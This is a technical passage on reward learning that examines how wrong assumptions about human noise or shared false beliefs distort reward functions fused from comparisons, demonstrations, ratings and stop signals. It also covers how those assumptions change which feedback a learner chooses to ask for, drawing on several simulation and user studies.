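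The Boltzmann formula tends to produce compromises of this kind. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the likelihood of any choice, plotted against one of the weights, has at most one peak. The product of several such likelihoods also has at most one peak. With a flat prior over that weight, the learner can therefore never conclude that the penalty for a mark is either about 0 points or about 10 but nothing in between.

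A cost estimate of 5 points can still be a reasonable basis for the robot's next move. A learner that gave 0 and 10 equal probability would have the same average, and its robot would choose the same route because the score is proportional to the cost of a mark. The two learners differ when more evidence comes in. Suppose the true cost is 0 and they receive a reliable new estimate of 0, again with a standard deviation of 1. The learner that gave 0 and 10 equal probability now almost rules out 10. The learner that multiplied moves only from 5 to 3.3, and it needs nine such estimates to get within 1 point of the truth.

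### How errors spread in Bayesian statistics

Statisticians have the same problem when they combine several data sets in one model. They call each data set, together with the assumptions used to interpret it, a module. Jacob, Murray and colleagues (2017), in *Better together?*, warn that a wrong assumption in one module can distort the estimates from other modules, often unpredictably.

One of their examples has 100 good measurements of a quantity whose true value is 0, and 1,000 measurements from a source that reads 1 too high. The joint model allows for a bias in the second source but assumes it is probably small, with a standard deviation of 0.1. They report that the good measurements alone give an estimate of 0.06, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Adding the other 1,000 moves the estimate to 0.52 and reduces the standard deviation to 0.07, so the learner becomes more confident in a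 less accurate estimate. The joint model even predicted the good measurements worse than the prior, which uses no data.

The harm comes from underestimating the possible bias. If the model had allowed for biases of around 1, the estimate would have been 0.07, almost the same as without the biased source. If the model had included no bias, it would have been 0.95. A designer who adds 1,000 hasty ratings to 100 careful comparisons faces a similar risk, and the standard models of human ratings and comparisons have no term for bias.

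Collecting more data from both sources doesn't solve the problem. Pompe, Kasprzak and Jacob (2021), in *Asymptotics of cut distributions and robust modular inference using Posterior Bootstrap*, give an example in which two data sets of equal size share one unknown, θ₁. The model assumes that θ₁ is both the average of the first data set and the intercept of a line with unknown slope in the second, but the true average is 0 and the true intercept is 1. The joint estimate settles at 1/3. With 1,000 observations in each set, its standard deviation is about 0.03, which puts the true average 13 standard deviations away. With a million, the estimate is still 1/3 and the standard deviation is below 0.001.

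The estimate is 1/3 instead of 1/2 because a change in the slope can compensate for some of the mismatch in the second data set. A flexible module therefore shifts the estimate of the shared unknown less, but part of the error shows up in its other estimates. In this example, the slope is estimated as 1.33 when its true value is 1.

The contamination can also affect quantities that somebody has measured directly. Jacob and colleagues use data from 13 countries on human papillomavirus, which can cause cervical cancer. One module estimates infection rates from counts of infected women, and the other uses a regression to relate those rates to cancer cases. Statisticians suspect that the regression has the wrong form. When Jacob and colleagues fitted both modules together, the estimated infection rates of some countries changed. The joint model predicted the infection counts less well than the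 first module did alone, but it predicted the cancer cases better than an analysis that took the infection rates from the first module only. In effect, fitting the modules together changed the infection rates to make up for a poor regression.

*Bayesian inference for misspecified generative models* (2023) gives another example, in which a wrong assumption about how much the averages of several groups differ pulls the estimated averages too close to zero. This error then distorts the estimates of how noisy the measurements in each group are. In reward learning, the equivalent would be treating someone with unusual preferences as careless.

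Jacob and colleagues trace such problems to the assumption that an unknown means the same thing in every module. When a machine combines several kinds of feedback, that unknown is the reward function. A rating may reflect how well the robot did compared with what the person expected, while a stop signal may reflect how alarmed they were. If so, the reward function that best predicts ratings needn't be the one that best predicts stops, and neither has to match what the person wants.

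### When fusion does no such harm

If one reward function minimises the divergence in every channel, it also minimises the sum of the divergences, however much data each channel provides. Combining the channels then causes no harmful compromise. This happens when all the human models are right, or when every β is wrong by the same factor and the learner can rescale the reward. Errors by different factors are also harmless if the robot never has to trade one channel's features against another's. For example, the learner that gave safety a weight of 1 and speed a weight of 0.25 would still choose correctly between two equally safe routes.

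Fusion can also help when the channels disagree slightly. Suppose one channel gives an unbiased estimate with standard deviation s₁, and the other gives an estimate with standard deviation s₂ and a bias of b. If the learner doesn't know about the bias and combines them as in the rug example, the average squared error is lower than with the first channel alone exactly when

b² < s₁² + s₂²

The right-hand side is the variance of the difference between the two estimates. Fusion therefore helps as long as the bias is smaller than the gap that chance alone would typically produce between them. If both standard deviations are 1, fusion lowers the average squared error from 1 to 0.75 when the bias is 1, but raises it to 1.5 when the bias is 2.

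Statisticians who study ways of limiting a suspect module's influence reach a similar conclusion. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) notes that when the trusted module has little information, a limited contribution from a misspecified one can reduce uncertainty without adding much bias. *Bayesian Modular Inference for Copula Models with Potentially Misspecified Marginals* (2026) reports that combining modules in the ordinary way can be better than blocking a module's influence if the misspecification is only moderate.

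Whether a bias is moderate depends on the amount of data. With 100 times as many observations in each channel, both standard deviations fall from 1 to 0.1, and the largest acceptable bias falls from 1.41 to 0.14. A bias of 1, which was acceptable with less data, now makes the average squared error about 25 times as large as with the first channel alone.

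## Do errors in different kinds of feedback cancel out?

If the errors in different channels are unrelated, some of them can cancel out when the channels are combined. Suppose the coffee robot's owner answers comparisons as if marks on the rug were worse than they are, and gives ratings as if marks hardly mattered. The combined estimate may then be close to the truth. But a person can also be wrong about something that affects all their feedback, such as whether the marks wash out. Every channel is then wrong in the same direction, and combining them makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

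### Four channels in one objective

Baur and colleagues ran the most direct test of unrelated errors. Their learner infers one reward function from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops together. For ratings, it assumes that the person forms an impression of a trajectory, equal to its reward plus a random error, and gives it the score k if the impression falls between two cut-off points, ψₖ₋₁ and ψₖ:

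P(rating k | r) = F(ψₖ − r(ξ)) − F(ψₖ₋₁ − r(ξ))

F is the logistic curve, which gives the probability that the random error is below a given value. Comparisons and demonstrations follow the Boltzmann formula, and stops follow the model of a supervisor whose patience wears out.

The exact posterior is too hard to compute, so the learner approximates it. On the grids, a neural network gives the reward of each square a bell curve with its own mean and standard deviation. Training adjusts the network to maximise

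Σ expected log-likelihood of each channel's feedback − λ₁ × KL(bell curves ‖ prior) + λ₂ × consistency

To calculate the first part, the program draws rewards from the current bell curves and calculates how probable the feedback would be under those rewards. The KL term keeps the curves close to the prior. Demonstrations and stops depend on Q, the expected total reward after an action. Solving for Q again at every step of training would be slow, so a second network estimates it. The consistency term pushes the two networks towards estimates in which the reward for a step is about Q(s, a) − γ Q(s′, a′), where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. On the grids, this approach took about a thirtieth as long as a standard sampling method.

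The sum over channels is the product rule in logarithms, so a channel with a wrong human model counts in full.

### Misreading one channel at a time

Baur and colleagues tested the learner on three small grids, which they call cliff, sparse and trap. On each grid it received 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stretches of behaviour that a supervisor could stop, and a single demonstration. All the people were simulated. To create errors, the researchers changed how these people behaved without changing the learner's human model:

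- In comparisons, people had a β of 0.01 while the learner assumed 5, so their answers were practically coin tosses.
- In demonstrations, the person had a β of 0.1 while the learner assumed 10, so the person wandered almost at random.
- In ratings, people made an extra random error with a standard deviation of 2. The human model already allows for an error of about 1.8, so the total rose only to about 2.7.
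- In stops, the supervisor was 20 times more lenient than the learner assumed. When accumulated mistakes reached a reference level, the learner expected a stop with a probability of 86% at that step, but the real probability was 10%.

The table shows the robot's score in the tests with errors, averaged over ten runs. As before, a score of 0 means random behaviour and 100 matches a robot trained on the true reward function. The arrow in each cell points from the score with a correct human model to the score with a wrong one. "Alone" means that the learner had only that channel, and "fused" means that it had all four.

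| Channel with the error | Cliff, alone | Cliff, fused | Sparse, alone | Sparse, fused | Trap, alone | Trap, fused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 59 → 47 | 100 → 90 | 80 → 20 | 100 → 90 | 78 → 43 | 95 → 92 |
| Demonstrations | 80 → 15 | 100 → 38 | 95 → 10 | 100 → 50 | 47 → 43 | 95 → 73 |
| Ratings | 41 → 30 | 100 → 100 | 59 → 30 | 100 → 100 | 60 → 36 | 95 → 100 |
| Stops | 84 → 29 | 100 → 100 | 90 → 20 | 100 → 90 | 46 → 46 | 95 → 100 |
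| All four | | 100 → 43 | | 100 → 50 | | 95 → 54 |

Errors in comparisons, ratings or stops had almost no effect on the fused learner, although the same errors often ruined a learner that relied on one of these channels alone. The error in the demonstration did harm the fused learner. On the cliff and sparse grids, misreading the demonstration did as much damage as misreading all four channels.

Small differences in the table mean little. On the sparse grid, the scores and their standard errors are consistent with every run scoring either about 100 or about 0. A score of 90 would mean that one run in ten failed, and a score of 50 would mean that five did. Five failures against one could be chance (p is about 0.14), but the cliff grid shows the same pattern more clearly, with a gap of 52 points and a standard error of about 16.

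Unrelated errors seem to cancel to some extent. When it misread all four channels, the fused learner scored 43, 50 and 54 on the three grids. Learners that had only one channel, and misread it, averaged 30, 20 and 42. But the fused learner had far more feedback, so cancellation may explain only part of the difference.

### Why one demonstration did so much damage

The demonstration was one of several hundred pieces of feedback, but the learner gave it far more weight than any single comparison. In the simulation, people compared trajectories by their average reward per step over ten steps. If one trajectory is better by a total of 1 point, the averages differ by only 0.1, and at β = 5 the learner's model gives people a 38% chance of picking the worse one. A wrong answer is therefore only mild evidence against the true reward function. If a demonstrator gives up 1 point over the whole route,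 however, then at β = 10 the bound exp(−βΔ), applied to each step, limits the demonstration's likelihood under the true reward function to e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000.

Random answers also do less harm when there are many of them. Sixty-four coin tosses favour no particular reward function, so the learner mainly infers that the options are about equally good, and feedback from the other channels can easily outweigh that. A single random walk always leads somewhere, and the learner infers that the person wanted to go there. If this explanation is right, more careless demonstrations might mislead the learner less, because they would wander in different directions. Baur and colleagues used more demonstrations on their harder control tasks, but they tested these errors only on the grids.

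The errors also differed greatly in size. The learner overestimated β by a factor of 500 for comparisons and 100 for demonstrations, while the noise added to the ratings was only slightly larger than the error the learner already expected. So the table doesn't show that ratings are safer than demonstrations. It also covers only errors that one would expect to cancel, since most were extra randomness and the simulated people made them separately in each kind of feedback.

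### A misread channel can be worse than none

To find out whether the learner would have done better without the demonstration, you would ideally compare it with one that had only comparisons, ratings and stops. Baur and colleagues didn't test any combination of three channels, but they did test every pair, with correct human models:

| Feedback | Cliff | Sparse | Trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four, with the demonstration misread | 38 | 50 | 73 |
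| Comparisons and ratings | 92 | 82 | 90 |
| Comparisons and stops | 77 | 85 | 86 |
| Ratings and stops | 72 | 71 | 64 |
| Comparisons only | 59 | 80 | 78 |

On the cliff and sparse grids, every pair did better than the four channels with a misread demonstration. The 64 comparisons alone also did better on all three grids, though the gap on the trap grid is small enough to be chance. Including the misread demonstration therefore probably made the results worse.

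Leaving out demonstrations lowers performance if the model of the human demonstrator was correct. On the cliff grid, the best pair of channels without demonstrations scored 92, 8 points less than all four channels with correct models and 54 points more than all four with the demonstration misread. Leaving demonstrations out therefore gives a higher expected score if the chance of such a misreading is above 13%. The same calculation gives thresholds of 30% for the sparse grid and 24% for the trap grid. These thresholds apply only when the demonstrator acts almost at random and the learner expects near-perfect behaviour. With a milder error, demonstrations would be worth keeping at higher chances of misreading.

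### Averaging six kinds of feedback

An earlier study by Metz and colleagues covers more kinds of feedback and harder tasks. They simulated ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and descriptive comparisons. A description gives a score to a whole group of similar situations and actions, and a descriptive comparison says which of two such groups is better. The ten tasks included moving simulated bodies such as a cheetah or a humanoid, sweeping an object with a robot arm, and driving on a motorway. For each kind of feedback, they generated 10,000 pieces, trained a separate reward function on them, and then trained an agent to score well on that function.

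They also tested how noise affects each of the six kinds of feedback, using a single number to set the noise level for all of them. They usually added the noise to the rewards used to generate the feedback, which changes a comparison mainly when the two options are nearly equal. For demonstrations, they added noise to the recorded positions and actions, which is simpler but less realistic than simulating a person who performs the task badly.

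Descriptions were the most robust to noise. Reward functions learned from ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with the true reward function, while the correlation for demonstrations was lower from the start and changed less. However, this correlation predicted the agents' performance poorly. Some agents did nearly as well as an expert with a reward function that correlated weakly with the true one, and moderate noise sometimes improved performance, especially with corrections. Metz and colleagues suspect that noise makes the learner less likely to give near-ties too much weight.

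The noise tests cover each kind of feedback alone, so they don't show whether combining several kinds cancels out the errors. Metz and colleagues combined the six reward functions by putting their outputs on a common scale and averaging them. The combined reward performed as well as the best single kind of feedback for the cheetah, but no better than the average single kind for a walking robot.

A smaller preliminary experiment on the cheetah suggests one reason. Of the kinds of feedback used alone, corrections did worst. Every pair without corrections did better than either of its members alone, and combinations of three also did much better without corrections. As with the misread demonstration, leaving out a bad channel helped more than keeping it and adding good ones.

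The method of combining feedback may also matter. When Baur and colleagues trained a separate reward function for each of their four channels and averaged the results, the robot scored 55 on the cliff grid and 47 on the trap grid. With joint inference, it scored 100 and 95. Separately trained reward functions can differ even on a common scale, for example in how they spread credit over the steps of a route. So the mixed results for the six kinds of feedback aren't strong evidence against fusion itself.

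Metz and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the reward functions with less uncertainty. Each reward function consists of several models, and the less their predictions differ, the more weight it gets. This can identify a channel with too little data, but not one with a consistent bias. If everybody's ratings are too generous in the same way, all the models trained on them will make the same mistake, and the biased channel will get a high weight.

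Some of the six kinds of feedback also share a source. The program that generates the feedback uses the same expert trajectory both as a demonstration and as the improved version in a correction. Any flaw in the expert's behaviour therefore appears in both, so their agreement is not evidence that either is right.

### The arithmetic of a shared error

People can cause the same problem. Suppose the coffee robot's owner wrongly believes that marks on the rug wash out. The owner will drive the robot along the shorter route across the rug in a demonstration, choose that route in a comparison, rate it highly and leave the stop button alone when the robot takes it. All four kinds of feedback will make it look as if the owner doesn't mind permanent marks.

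Let each of k channels give an estimate of what a mark costs, equal to the true cost plus a shared error b and a random error with standard deviation σ. The learner doesn't know about b, so it averages the estimates. The random errors partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the average is σ / √k. The shared error doesn't cancel, so the average is typically off by b however many channels there are. Measured in the learner's own standard deviations, the distance from the truth is

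b / (σ / √k) = b√k / σ

This grows with every channel. The table sets σ to 1 and compares two cases. In one, every channel has the same error of 1. In the other, each channel has its own error, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Channels | Learner's standard deviation | Shared error: what remains | Shared error: chance that the 95% interval contains the truth | Separate errors: what typically remains | Separate errors: chance that the 95% interval contains the truth |
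|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 83% | 1 | 83% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 48% | 0.5 | 83% |
| 16 | 0.25 | 1 | 2% | 0.25 | 83% |

Separate errors make the learner somewhat overconfident, but this doesn't get worse as it adds channels, and its estimate keeps improving. With a shared error, the bias stays the same while the learner's confidence grows until its stated range almost never contains the truth. If only one channel has an error and the rest are sound, the result is better still, because the error shrinks to b / k. (This assumes equal weights. The misread demonstration did so much harm because its weight was far from equal.)

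In practice, different channels will often share some of their errors. If the errors of every pair of channels have a correlation of ρ, then k channels reduce the error only as much as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones would. With ρ = 0.5, four channels are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and no number of channels is equivalent to more than 2.

Shared errors are also hard to detect. Subtracting one channel's estimate from another's removes the shared error b, so the channels agree as well as they would if they were all correct. A learner that checks for conflicts between channels will therefore miss the error.

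### When people are wrong about the world

In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) tested whether a false belief affects several kinds of feedback. In their trial, 211 people, mostly students, helped an elf plan routes to a cookie across grids full of holes. Some saw the grids drawn as dry grass and others as ice. Each person then read a randomly assigned notice saying either that the ground was stable and the edges were safe, or that the tiles were extremely slippery and sloped towards the holes. The goal was the same for everyone. The elf never carried out the plans, so nobody could learn from watching her slip or succeed.

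After reading the notice, people rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a route beside the holes. They then gave three kinds of feedback in random order: choosing between two routes, dragging parts of a planned route to correct it, and interrupting a plan by placing obstacles that made Elfie find another way from that point. Placing obstacles resembles a stop signal but gives people more control, because an obstacle's position also affects where Elfie goes next. The researchers scored all three kinds on one scale, by whether the resulting routes were closer to the best ones for slippery ground or for stable ground.

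The notices changed what people believed, and people who saw more danger gave more cautious feedback. The notices' effect on feedback through measured belief, called the indirect effect, averaged −0.46 standard deviations over the two backgrounds, with a 95% interval from −0.65 to −0.28. It is negative because people who read that the ground was stable saw less danger and sent Elfie closer to the holes. The notices also had an effect of −0.48 on grass and −0.66 on ice that the measured belief didn't explain. In total, they shifted the feedback by about one standard deviation on each background.

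That unexplained part has several possible causes. A single rating from 1 to 5 is a crude measure of belief, and some people may have done what the notice seemed to ask for, although Shaheen and colleagues worded it as a description of the ground, not an instruction. They also randomised the notices but not the beliefs, so the trial is strong evidence that information about the ground changes feedback, but somewhat weaker evidence about how much of that change happens because the information alters people's beliefs about slipping.

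The three kinds of feedback showed no detectable difference in response (the smallest p-value was 0.12). Shaheen and colleagues conclude that the effect is consistent across the three, but only about half the participants saw each background, so the tests could easily have missed a moderate difference. To show that the effects are equal, the researchers would need an interval that rules out any difference large enough to matter.

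Fusing two kinds of feedback can leave an error in place even when a false belief affects them unequally. If the belief shifts comparisons by 0.3 and corrections by 0.6 in the same direction, their average is still off by 0.45. The learner could at most notice that the two disagree by 0.3, which is less than the error in the average.

No learner inferred a reward function from this feedback, so the trial doesn't show how far a false belief would mislead one. It could be far, judging by the values the researchers used to calculate the best routes. Each step loses 1 point, falling into a hole loses 100, and on slippery ground a step beside a hole ends in a fall one time in three. Someone who believes the ground is slippery will accept a detour of ten steps to avoid a single square beside a hole. A learner that knows the ground is stable, and assumes that people plan well, has to conclude from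 the detour that they dislike being beside a hole by at least 10 points. Comparisons, corrections and interventions would all support that conclusion.

Real misunderstandings are usually subtler than the difference between the two notices, and people can correct some of them by watching the robot work. But as Shaheen and colleagues point out, a cautious person may never let the robot try the action that would prove them wrong. A learner could also try to infer the person's beliefs along with the reward function, but that creates other difficulties.

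### When people are wrong about the robot

People also have beliefs about what the robot can do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. Someone who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road. If the car learns from this preference but drives less than perfectly, it may go over the edge.

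Their model keeps the usual comparison formula but replaces each trajectory's reward, r(ξ), with Σ A(s, a), the sum of the advantages of its actions. The advantage A(s, a) is how much better taking action a in state s is than acting as the robot usually would there, assuming the robot then behaves as the person expects. Two people who want the same thing can therefore give opposite answers if one trusts the robot and the other doesn't.

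Dandekar and colleagues tested this in simulation on a 7 × 7 grid with a goal and two cliff squares. The agent made some of its moves at random, and the simulated person giving the comparisons had a right or wrong belief about how many. The table shows the agent's average total reward after training.

| Random moves, as the person believes | None in reality | 10% in reality | 30% in reality | 50% in reality |
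|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | 3.1 | −4.1 | −8.5 |
| 10% | 3.5 | 1.5 | −4.9 | −10.9 |
| 30% | 1.7 | −0.9 | −3.7 | −8.2 |
| 50% | 3.5 | −0.3 | −4.1 | −7.4 |

In three of the four columns, the agent did best when the person's belief about it was correct. The exception was the agent that made 10% of its moves at random, which did better when the person believed it was flawless. In this experiment, doubting a flawless agent did more harm than believing a flawed one was flawless, although Dandekar and colleagues emphasise the danger of the second mistake. Believing the agent was flawless lowered its score by 0.4 points when 30% of its moves were random and by 1.1 when half were. Doubting a flawless agent lowered its score by between 4.4 and 6.2 points.

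They also prove a limit on the loss. If the person misjudges the value of one action in one state by δ, and gives comparisons without random errors, the agent loses at most δ / (1 − γ), which is 10δ for a discount factor γ of 0.9. For several misjudgements, they replace δ with the largest one, but this limit should be twice as high. Suppose one action is worth 1.5 points and another 0, and the person underrates the better one by 1 and overrates the worse one by 1. The person then believes the actions are worth 0.5 and 1, so they pick the worse one and lose 1.5 points, although neither misjudgement is larger than 1.

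Dandekar and colleagues tested whether real people's answers depend on such beliefs by asking participants to compare pairs of clips from a driving simulator. Both clips in each pair showed legal driving, but one was faster and the other more careful. Beforehand, one group watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift between lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. People who had seen the crash preferred the careful clips more often than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). If you picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the chance that the person who saw the crash was more cautious would be 31 percentage points higher than the chance that the other person was.

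The effect is small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis also left out many answers. Only 146 of the 259 participants passed the attention checks, and the researchers removed eight of those at random to make the groups equal. They counted only the answers that people said they were extremely confident about. The crash may also have made people more careful about driving in general, not just more doubtful about this car. Still, the result fits what Shaheen and colleagues found about beliefs about the ground.

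The driving study used only comparisons, so it doesn't show that beliefs about a robot's abilities affect several kinds of feedback. These beliefs probably affect ratings and stops too, since somebody who thinks the coffee robot is clumsy will stop it sooner when it passes close to a vase. They may matter less in demonstrations, because the person does the steering. If so, combining demonstrations with comparisons could expose a false belief about the robot, whereas a false belief about the rug would distort both.

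Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling people about the robot's known limits and showing them typical examples of its current behaviour before asking for feedback. This would correct people's beliefs about the robot, so it could improve every channel that depends on those beliefs, which adding another channel can't do. The examples have to be representative, because showing everybody only the robot's successes would create a new shared error.

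## How does a wrong human model change which questions the machine asks?

Many systems choose what feedback to ask for, which researchers call active learning. They can ask the owner to choose between two routes, request a demonstration from a particular starting point, or set off along a route and see whether the owner stops them. The learner uses its human model to predict how much each request would teach it, so a wrong β affects both which question it chooses and how it interprets the answer.

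### Choosing the most informative question

The usual rule is to pick the request with the highest expected information gain, which is the average drop in the entropy of the learner's posterior. For a request x with possible answers c,

gain(x) = H(r) − Σ P(c | x) × H(r | c, x)

where H(r) is the entropy now and H(r | c, x) is the entropy after answer c. Jeon and colleagues point out that this works for any feedback that fits their scheme, so the learner can rank a comparison against a demonstration in the same unit, bits. It can also subtract a cost for the person's time.

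The coffee robot's even prior has an entropy of 1 bit. If the robot asks the owner to compare going round the rug with going across it, either answer leaves 0.84 bits of uncertainty at β = 1, so the gain is 0.16 bits. If it asks the owner to compare going round with stopping before the rug, the gain is zero, because careful and hurried owners both prefer going round by 0.5 points.

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, write the same quantity another way:

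gain(x) = H(c | x) − Σ P(r) × H(c | r, x)

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew what the person wanted, which comes from the person's unreliability. A good question is therefore hard for the learner to predict but easy for the person to answer. An older method scores questions only by how hard the answer is to predict, and Bıyık and colleagues prove that a choice between two identical routes gets the highest possible score.

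The assumed β determines the second term. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a car that is learning how fast its owner likes to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 mph. The car asks whether 24.9 or 25.1 mph is better. With a very high β, the learner calculates that the answer will halve the range. But a real person can't tell the two speeds apart, so the answer gives almost no information.

A wrong β can also make the learner stop asking too soon. Bıyık and colleagues have it stop when the expected information gain from even the best question is less than the burden of asking it. Suppose the coffee robot's owner has a β of 1 and the burden of each question is set at 0.1 bits. After one answer about the rug, a learner with the right β expects another 0.13 bits from repeating the question, so it asks again. A learner that assumes β = 5 has only 0.06 bits of entropy left, so no question can be expected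 to gain 0.1 bits. It stops after one answer, even though the owner's answers are wrong 27% of the time.

### Why the best channel depends on β

Ghosal and colleagues calculated how much information a learner could gain from the best possible demonstration, comparison and stop signal on their coloured grid, using the same β for all three. Demonstrations, in which the person picks from every possible route, gave the most information when people were reliable, but at low β comparisons gave the learner more.

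This is because a large choice set can contain many uninformative options. Suppose the owner wants the mug on one of four desks, and the robot considers each desk equally likely. The room has 20 possible places for the mug. The right desk scores 1 point and everywhere else scores 0. In a demonstration, the owner steers the robot to any of the 20 places, while in a comparison, the owner chooses between two desks.

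| β for both channels | Gain from a comparison (bits) | Gain from a demonstration (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.022 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 0.080 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 1.65 |

At β = 5, most demonstrations end at the right desk, so a single demonstration nearly settles which desk is right. A comparison gives the learner at most half a bit, because half the time the right desk isn't one of the two options and the owner picks at random. At β = 0.5, 77% of demonstrations end somewhere other than a desk and give the learner no information, whereas a comparison offers only desks.

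Ghosal and colleagues explain their result with a similar but more abstract example. Some options are very good under one reward function and very bad under its opposite, and a larger number are only mildly good or bad. An unreliable demonstrator often picks a mild option, while a comparison can offer the two extremes. But a comparison may concern something the person doesn't care about, and this is more likely when the learner is unsure of more things. If the learner is unsure of only one thing, a comparison gives more information than a demonstration at every β.

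The desk example also shows that a learner can choose the wrong question even when its errors are the same size in every channel. With plenty of data, a learner that overestimates every β by the same factor can compensate by rescaling the reward. But if the owner's β is 1 in both channels and the learner assumes 5, it requests a demonstration, expecting to gain 1.65 bits. Even if it interpreted the demonstration correctly, it would gain only 0.045 bits on average, about half of what a comparison would have given.

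### Choosing badly and reading badly

Ghosal and colleagues separated the two effects by simulating four learners. Each used either the right β or a default to choose its questions, and either the right β or the default to interpret the answers. They ran this test in three settings:

| People's real β | Default β | What mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations 0.1, comparisons 10, stops 1 | 1 | Mainly choosing |
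| Demonstrations 1, comparisons 0.5, stops 0.1 | 10 | Mainly interpreting |
| Highest for comparisons | Too high for every channel | Choosing, but interpreting more than in the first setting |

In the first setting, the default β is ten times too high for demonstrations and ten times too low for comparisons. A learner that chooses with the right β asks for comparisons. Interpreting them with the default β then does little harm, because underestimating β is much less harmful than overestimating it. In the second setting, demonstrations are the best kind of feedback, and a learner using the default β mostly asks for them anyway. Its errors come from interpreting them with a β of 10 instead of 1.

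The desk example reproduces the first setting on a smaller scale. Suppose the owner steers badly, with a β of 0.5, but answers comparisons well, with a β of 5, and the learner assumes a β of 2 for both. The learner asks for a demonstration because it expects 0.27 bits from one and 0.24 from a comparison. In fact, a demonstration provides 0.009 bits and a comparison provides 0.47. If the mug ends up on the first desk, the learner infers odds of 7.4 to 1 for that desk over any other, when the right odds are 1.6 to 1. If it had asked for a comparison, it would also have inferred 7.4 to 1, but the right odds would have been 148 to 1, so it would only have been too cautious.

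Choosing questions with the wrong β therefore matters when it makes the learner prefer the wrong channel. When the learner interprets the feedback, a wrong β matters most if it is too high for the channel the learner ends up using. All three settings fit this explanation, but they all use one kind of grid. In the two settings with known values, most of the errors were tenfold or larger, so the results don't show how much a twofold error would matter.

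### A test with seven people

Ghosal and colleagues also tried this with seven people aged 21 to 58. Each person saw five reward functions, which set the points for each colour, and gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each function. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard. People used the arrow keys to steer a marker that moved six steps a second and kept moving in its last direction if they pressed nothing. For comparisons, they had unlimited time and saw both routes drawn on the grid, with a count of the steps on each colour.

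The researchers held out each of the five reward functions in turn, estimated the person's β in each channel from the other four, and then let the learner infer the one held out, for 35 trials in total. Compared with assuming β = 1 throughout, using the estimated β lowered regret when the learner used demonstrations alone (p = 0.02) and when it chose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference with comparisons alone (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly.

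Ghosal and colleagues conclude that the right β is especially important when a learner chooses between channels. Their study provides some evidence for this, but it is weak. A smaller p-value can come from a more consistent improvement rather than a larger one, and they report no test of whether the improvement was larger with two channels than with demonstrations alone. Five trials from one person resemble each other, so 35 trials from seven people carry less information than 35 from different people. The study also can't separate the effect of β on how the learner chooses channels from its effect on how the learner interprets feedback, because both changed at once.

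The awkward controls guaranteed a large gap between the channels. A designer who noticed how badly people steered could have asked only for comparisons, without estimating any β. The study still shows that real people can be so much better at one channel than another that using a single default β does harm. It doesn't show how often ordinary controls produce such a gap.

### Should demonstrations come first?

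Many systems start with demonstrations and refine the result with comparisons. Mehta and Losey, for example, use demonstrations first, then corrections, then comparisons. They support this order by citing a theorem of Bıyık and colleagues that a learner gains at least as much information by collecting demonstrations before choosing its comparisons as by doing the reverse. The proof relies on a demonstration being equally informative whenever it arrives, because the learner doesn't choose it, while a comparison is more informative if the learner can tailor it to what the demonstrations left open.

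This argument works for a single comparison, but it works for a series only if the learner plans all its questions together. Bıyık and colleagues use a learner that picks its questions one at a time, and they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that picking the best next question doesn't guarantee a good series.

Jeon and colleagues found the same order in an experiment on grids of 25 × 25 squares, where the learner made ten requests and chose the kind of feedback each time. It did best by asking for demonstrations early and comparisons later. Demonstrations ruled out many reward functions at first but soon stopped helping, while comparisons worked more slowly and ended up more precise. However, the simulated people never made mistakes, and the learner ruled out every reward function that disagreed with any answer. This made β effectively infinite, which gives demonstrations their greatest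 advantage.

Ghosal and colleagues argue that their results show the rule is inadequate. The results don't really contradict the theorem, which covers only which kind of feedback should come first if the learner will receive both anyway. It doesn't establish that a demonstration is worth requesting. If somebody steers almost at random, starting with a demonstration takes up their time and adds almost nothing.

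The theorem also measures information using the learner's own human model. When that model is wrong, an early demonstration can make the learner undervalue later questions. Suppose the owner, with a β of 0.5, steers the mug to the first desk, and the learner assumes β = 5. The learner becomes 98% sure of that desk when it should be 35% sure. Its remaining entropy is only 0.17 bits, so all later comparisons seem nearly uninformative, even though the owner answers comparisons well. It is safer to use any demonstrations people have already given, with a realistic β, and to request new ones only from people who can give them well.

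### Planning questions for people who never err

Later methods for choosing between kinds of feedback mostly leave human error out. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, study a robot that knows its task but not which side effects people mind, such as broken vases. It can ask for approval of an action, a correction, a ranking of two actions or a demonstration, among other formats. The robot groups similar situations together and asks most often about the groups where recent feedback contradicted its predictions. It then picks the format f with the highest score:

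score(f) = ψ(f) / (V(f) × C(f)) + √(log t / (n(f) + ε))

ψ is the probability that the person responds in that format, C is the effort it takes, t is the current round, n is the number of responses so far in that format, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The second part raises the score of formats the robot has rarely used. V measures how far the robot's predictions are from the labels people have given. The paper calls V the information gain, but the printed formula divides by it, so a format scores higher when the predictions already match the labels.

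None of these quantities measures how often people are wrong. Anand and Saisubramanian assume that any feedback given is accurate, and in most of their tests the simulated person chose only among safe actions. Their method caused about as many side effects as Ghosal and colleagues' β-based method, or fewer. They attribute the β-based method's extra side effects to a reward function that didn't fully distinguish mild ones from severe ones. When people don't make mistakes, β has little to correct, so the comparison doesn't show which method would work better with real people.

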